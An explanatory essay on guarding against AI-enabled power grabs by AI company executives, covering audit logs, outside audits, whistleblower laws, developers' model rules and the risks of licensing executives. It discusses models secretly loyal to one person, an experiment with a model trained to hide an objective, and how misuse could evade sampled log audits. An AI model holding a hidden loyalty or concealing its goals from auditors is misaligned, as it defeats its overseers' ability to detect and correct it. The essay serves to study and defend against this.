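No American nuclear weapon has ever exploded without authorisation. It is hard to know how much screening staff has contributed to this, because the weapons also have electronic locks and nobody may be alone with one. The ban on being alone with a weapon works even if screening has missed a dangerous person.

The president, the most powerful person in the nuclear system, has never had to pass this screening. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Voters choose presidents, which is a reason not to let officials disqualify one. That reason doesn't apply to the head of an AI company, whom voters don't choose.

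### Limiting leaders without judging them

Forethought recommends measures against AI-enabled coups that would apply to any chief executive, whatever their character. It makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, and thinks those who did would probably start with more modest aims. It advises developers to make their security "robust against senior executives", so that a chief executive could not use a version of a model that lacks safeguards just because they were in charge.

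The company could require two people to approve any large internal use of its strongest model. It would log who asked for the work, what it was for and how much computing it used, and send a copy to a board committee or outside evaluator so that the executive could not edit the record. This would help enforce the promise about computing power that Amodei wants companies to make.

A log is useful only if somebody can recognise misuse in it. Suppose an executive's plan takes 60 sessions with a model, and auditors read a random 5% of all sessions. If they recognised every session from the plan that they read, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But many steps in such a plan would look like ordinary business. If the auditors recognised only one in ten of those sessions, their chance would fall to 26%.

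Forethought also recommends outside audits to check whether a model is secretly loyal to one person. Auditors would examine the model, its training data and its training code. An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 suggests that this access is important. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. A real conspirator would probably hide a loyalty more carefully than the researchers hid this objective, so the result may make such audits look easier than they are.

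Whistleblowers could report what logs and auditors missed, if the company still had staff who could see what the executive was doing. The California and Illinois laws mainly protect employees who work on serious safety risks, though others have some protection under general employment law. An engineer who notices that the chief executive has a private version of a model may not be among the protected staff, and what they report may not meet these laws' definition of a catastrophic risk.

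Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone. Government oversight, for example, does not depend on his consent. A good safeguard might also stop him from ever seeing an opportunity. Leaders have a reason to accept such limits in advance, because a rival might be the one who tries to take over.

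### Models that refuse their own developer

Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says the model should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic", and compares it to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to real checks, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

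The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contain a more general commitment that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used". OpenAI adds that it will not let people use its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. The passage does not mention requests from OpenAI's own leaders, so it protects against them less explicitly.

Anthropic's wording is unusual for a company rule because it instructs the product to disobey the company. It also distinguishes the organisation from the people in it. Anthropic's official decision-making processes have final authority on safety by default, but Claude should stop helping if it has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is trying to train it without authorisation. A chief executive acting alone would therefore have less authority over the model than one whose decision had gone through the proper process, but the distinction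 would offer no protection if the chief executive controlled that process.

The constitution covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models, and the company also has specialised models that do not fully follow it. Anthropic can also rewrite the document or train a model differently. An outside auditor could check whether a new model still refused to help Anthropic gain illegitimate power, and Illinois or another state could require the company to explain any change publicly.

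### The case for examining the person

The main argument for scrutinising individuals is that one person may control several companies, as Musk does. An auditor who looked only at xAI's models would not see what he could do by combining them with a satellite network, a social network and Tesla's robots. The state laws group companies under common control, but only to add up their revenue and decide whether a developer counts as large.

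Regulators could address part of this problem without examining Musk himself. American bank supervisors look at everything a bank's parent company owns, so that the parent cannot hide a risky business in a separate firm. An AI regulator could likewise treat companies with the same controlling owner as one group. It would have to identify that owner, but not judge whether he was trustworthy.

Another argument for rules on individuals is that fines on companies barely affect the people in charge. The largest fine that New York or Illinois can impose for a single violation is $3 million. Meta took in that much about every eight minutes in 2025, when its revenue was about $200 billion. Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta, so his share of the loss would be $390,000. A legislature could raise the fines, as the EU has done, but a large fine also hurts shareholders who could not outvote him. A ban from running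 an AI company would be harder for him to ignore.

Scrutiny of individual executives could also help where boards don't independently vet them. A founder who elects his own directors has in effect appointed himself, so nobody will examine him unless an outsider does.

### Giving governments power over executives

The strongest objection is that officials who decide who may run an AI company can use that power for other purposes. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientific work on the atomic bomb and later opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The official reasons included his associations with communists, which the government had known about for years. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

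In a more recent example, in April 2025, Trump revoked the security clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned within days.

If AI executives had needed a government licence in February 2026, Hegseth, the defence secretary, might have threatened to revoke that of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, during their dispute over military use. Anthropic would then have had to choose between keeping Amodei and keeping its policy. Vetting individual executives could therefore increase the concentration of power it is meant to prevent, by making every AI company depend on one government's goodwill.

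Supporters could reply that this depends on how the system works. British regulators must give reasons, and the people they punish can appeal to a tribunal. When the regulator fined Staley again in 2023, this time over what Barclays had told it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the tribunal upheld his ban from senior posts but cut the fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million. A law could also allow refusal only for proven misconduct, such as fraud or lying to a regulator, and not for political views or contract disputes. Tests for malevolent traits would be much easier to abuse than this criterion, because they involve more judgement and are wrong more often.

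These protections take time. Anthropic, for example, waited six months for the California court's final ruling. A chief executive who lost his licence for six months might be replaced before he got it back. A certificate like the one for company accounts is safer in this respect, because officials would have nothing to withhold in advance and would have to prove afterwards that the executive had signed something false.

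### Do structures outlast leaders?

In most industries, there is a good argument for focusing on boards, audits and voting rules rather than on leaders, because leaders come and go and these constraints will bind their successors. The argument is weaker at the leading AI companies, where leaders have so far lasted longer than corporate structures. OpenAI has changed its legal form and almost all of its board under Altman, and xAI became part of another company within three years of its founding, still under Musk.

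The choice between examining people and examining organisations is also less stark than the objection suggests. A rule that every chief executive must meet certain conditions applies to the office, so it would bind the next one too. The British regime has already outlasted the tenures of most of the bankers who were in charge when it began. Unless it also covered controlling shareholders, a rule for chief executives would do less about Zuckerberg's votes, because he could give up the office and keep them.

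### Threats against executives

Early on a Friday in April 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside, according to a criminal complaint described in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Later that day, Altman wrote that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and that he welcomed good-faith criticism. The New Yorker had published its long investigation of him that week.

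The more people treat one man as the danger in a public debate, the more likely a disturbed person is to conclude that attacking him would help. This is a real drawback of focusing on individuals, although Platformer's account does not show that the profile led to the attack. Days before the attack, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, leaving a note that read "no data centers". The councillor became a target over a building, so keeping the debate on organisations would not necessarily protect the people in them.

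Platformer's columnist condemned the violence but found the call for calm unconvincing. He wrote that Altman and other executives had spent a decade warning that AI could end humanity, and that OpenAI had lobbied against laws that would have restrained it. He also argued that people who can control AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. If he is right, legal scrutiny of executives might reduce the danger to them.

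Official scrutiny can also be less public than journalism. A bank regulator interviews a candidate in private, and the public usually learns only whether he got the job. But secrecy would make it harder to notice a regulator that was punishing or approving an executive because of his politics. A regulator could reduce both risks by publishing its criteria and the reasons for any refusal, while keeping home addresses, medical details and unproven complaints confidential.
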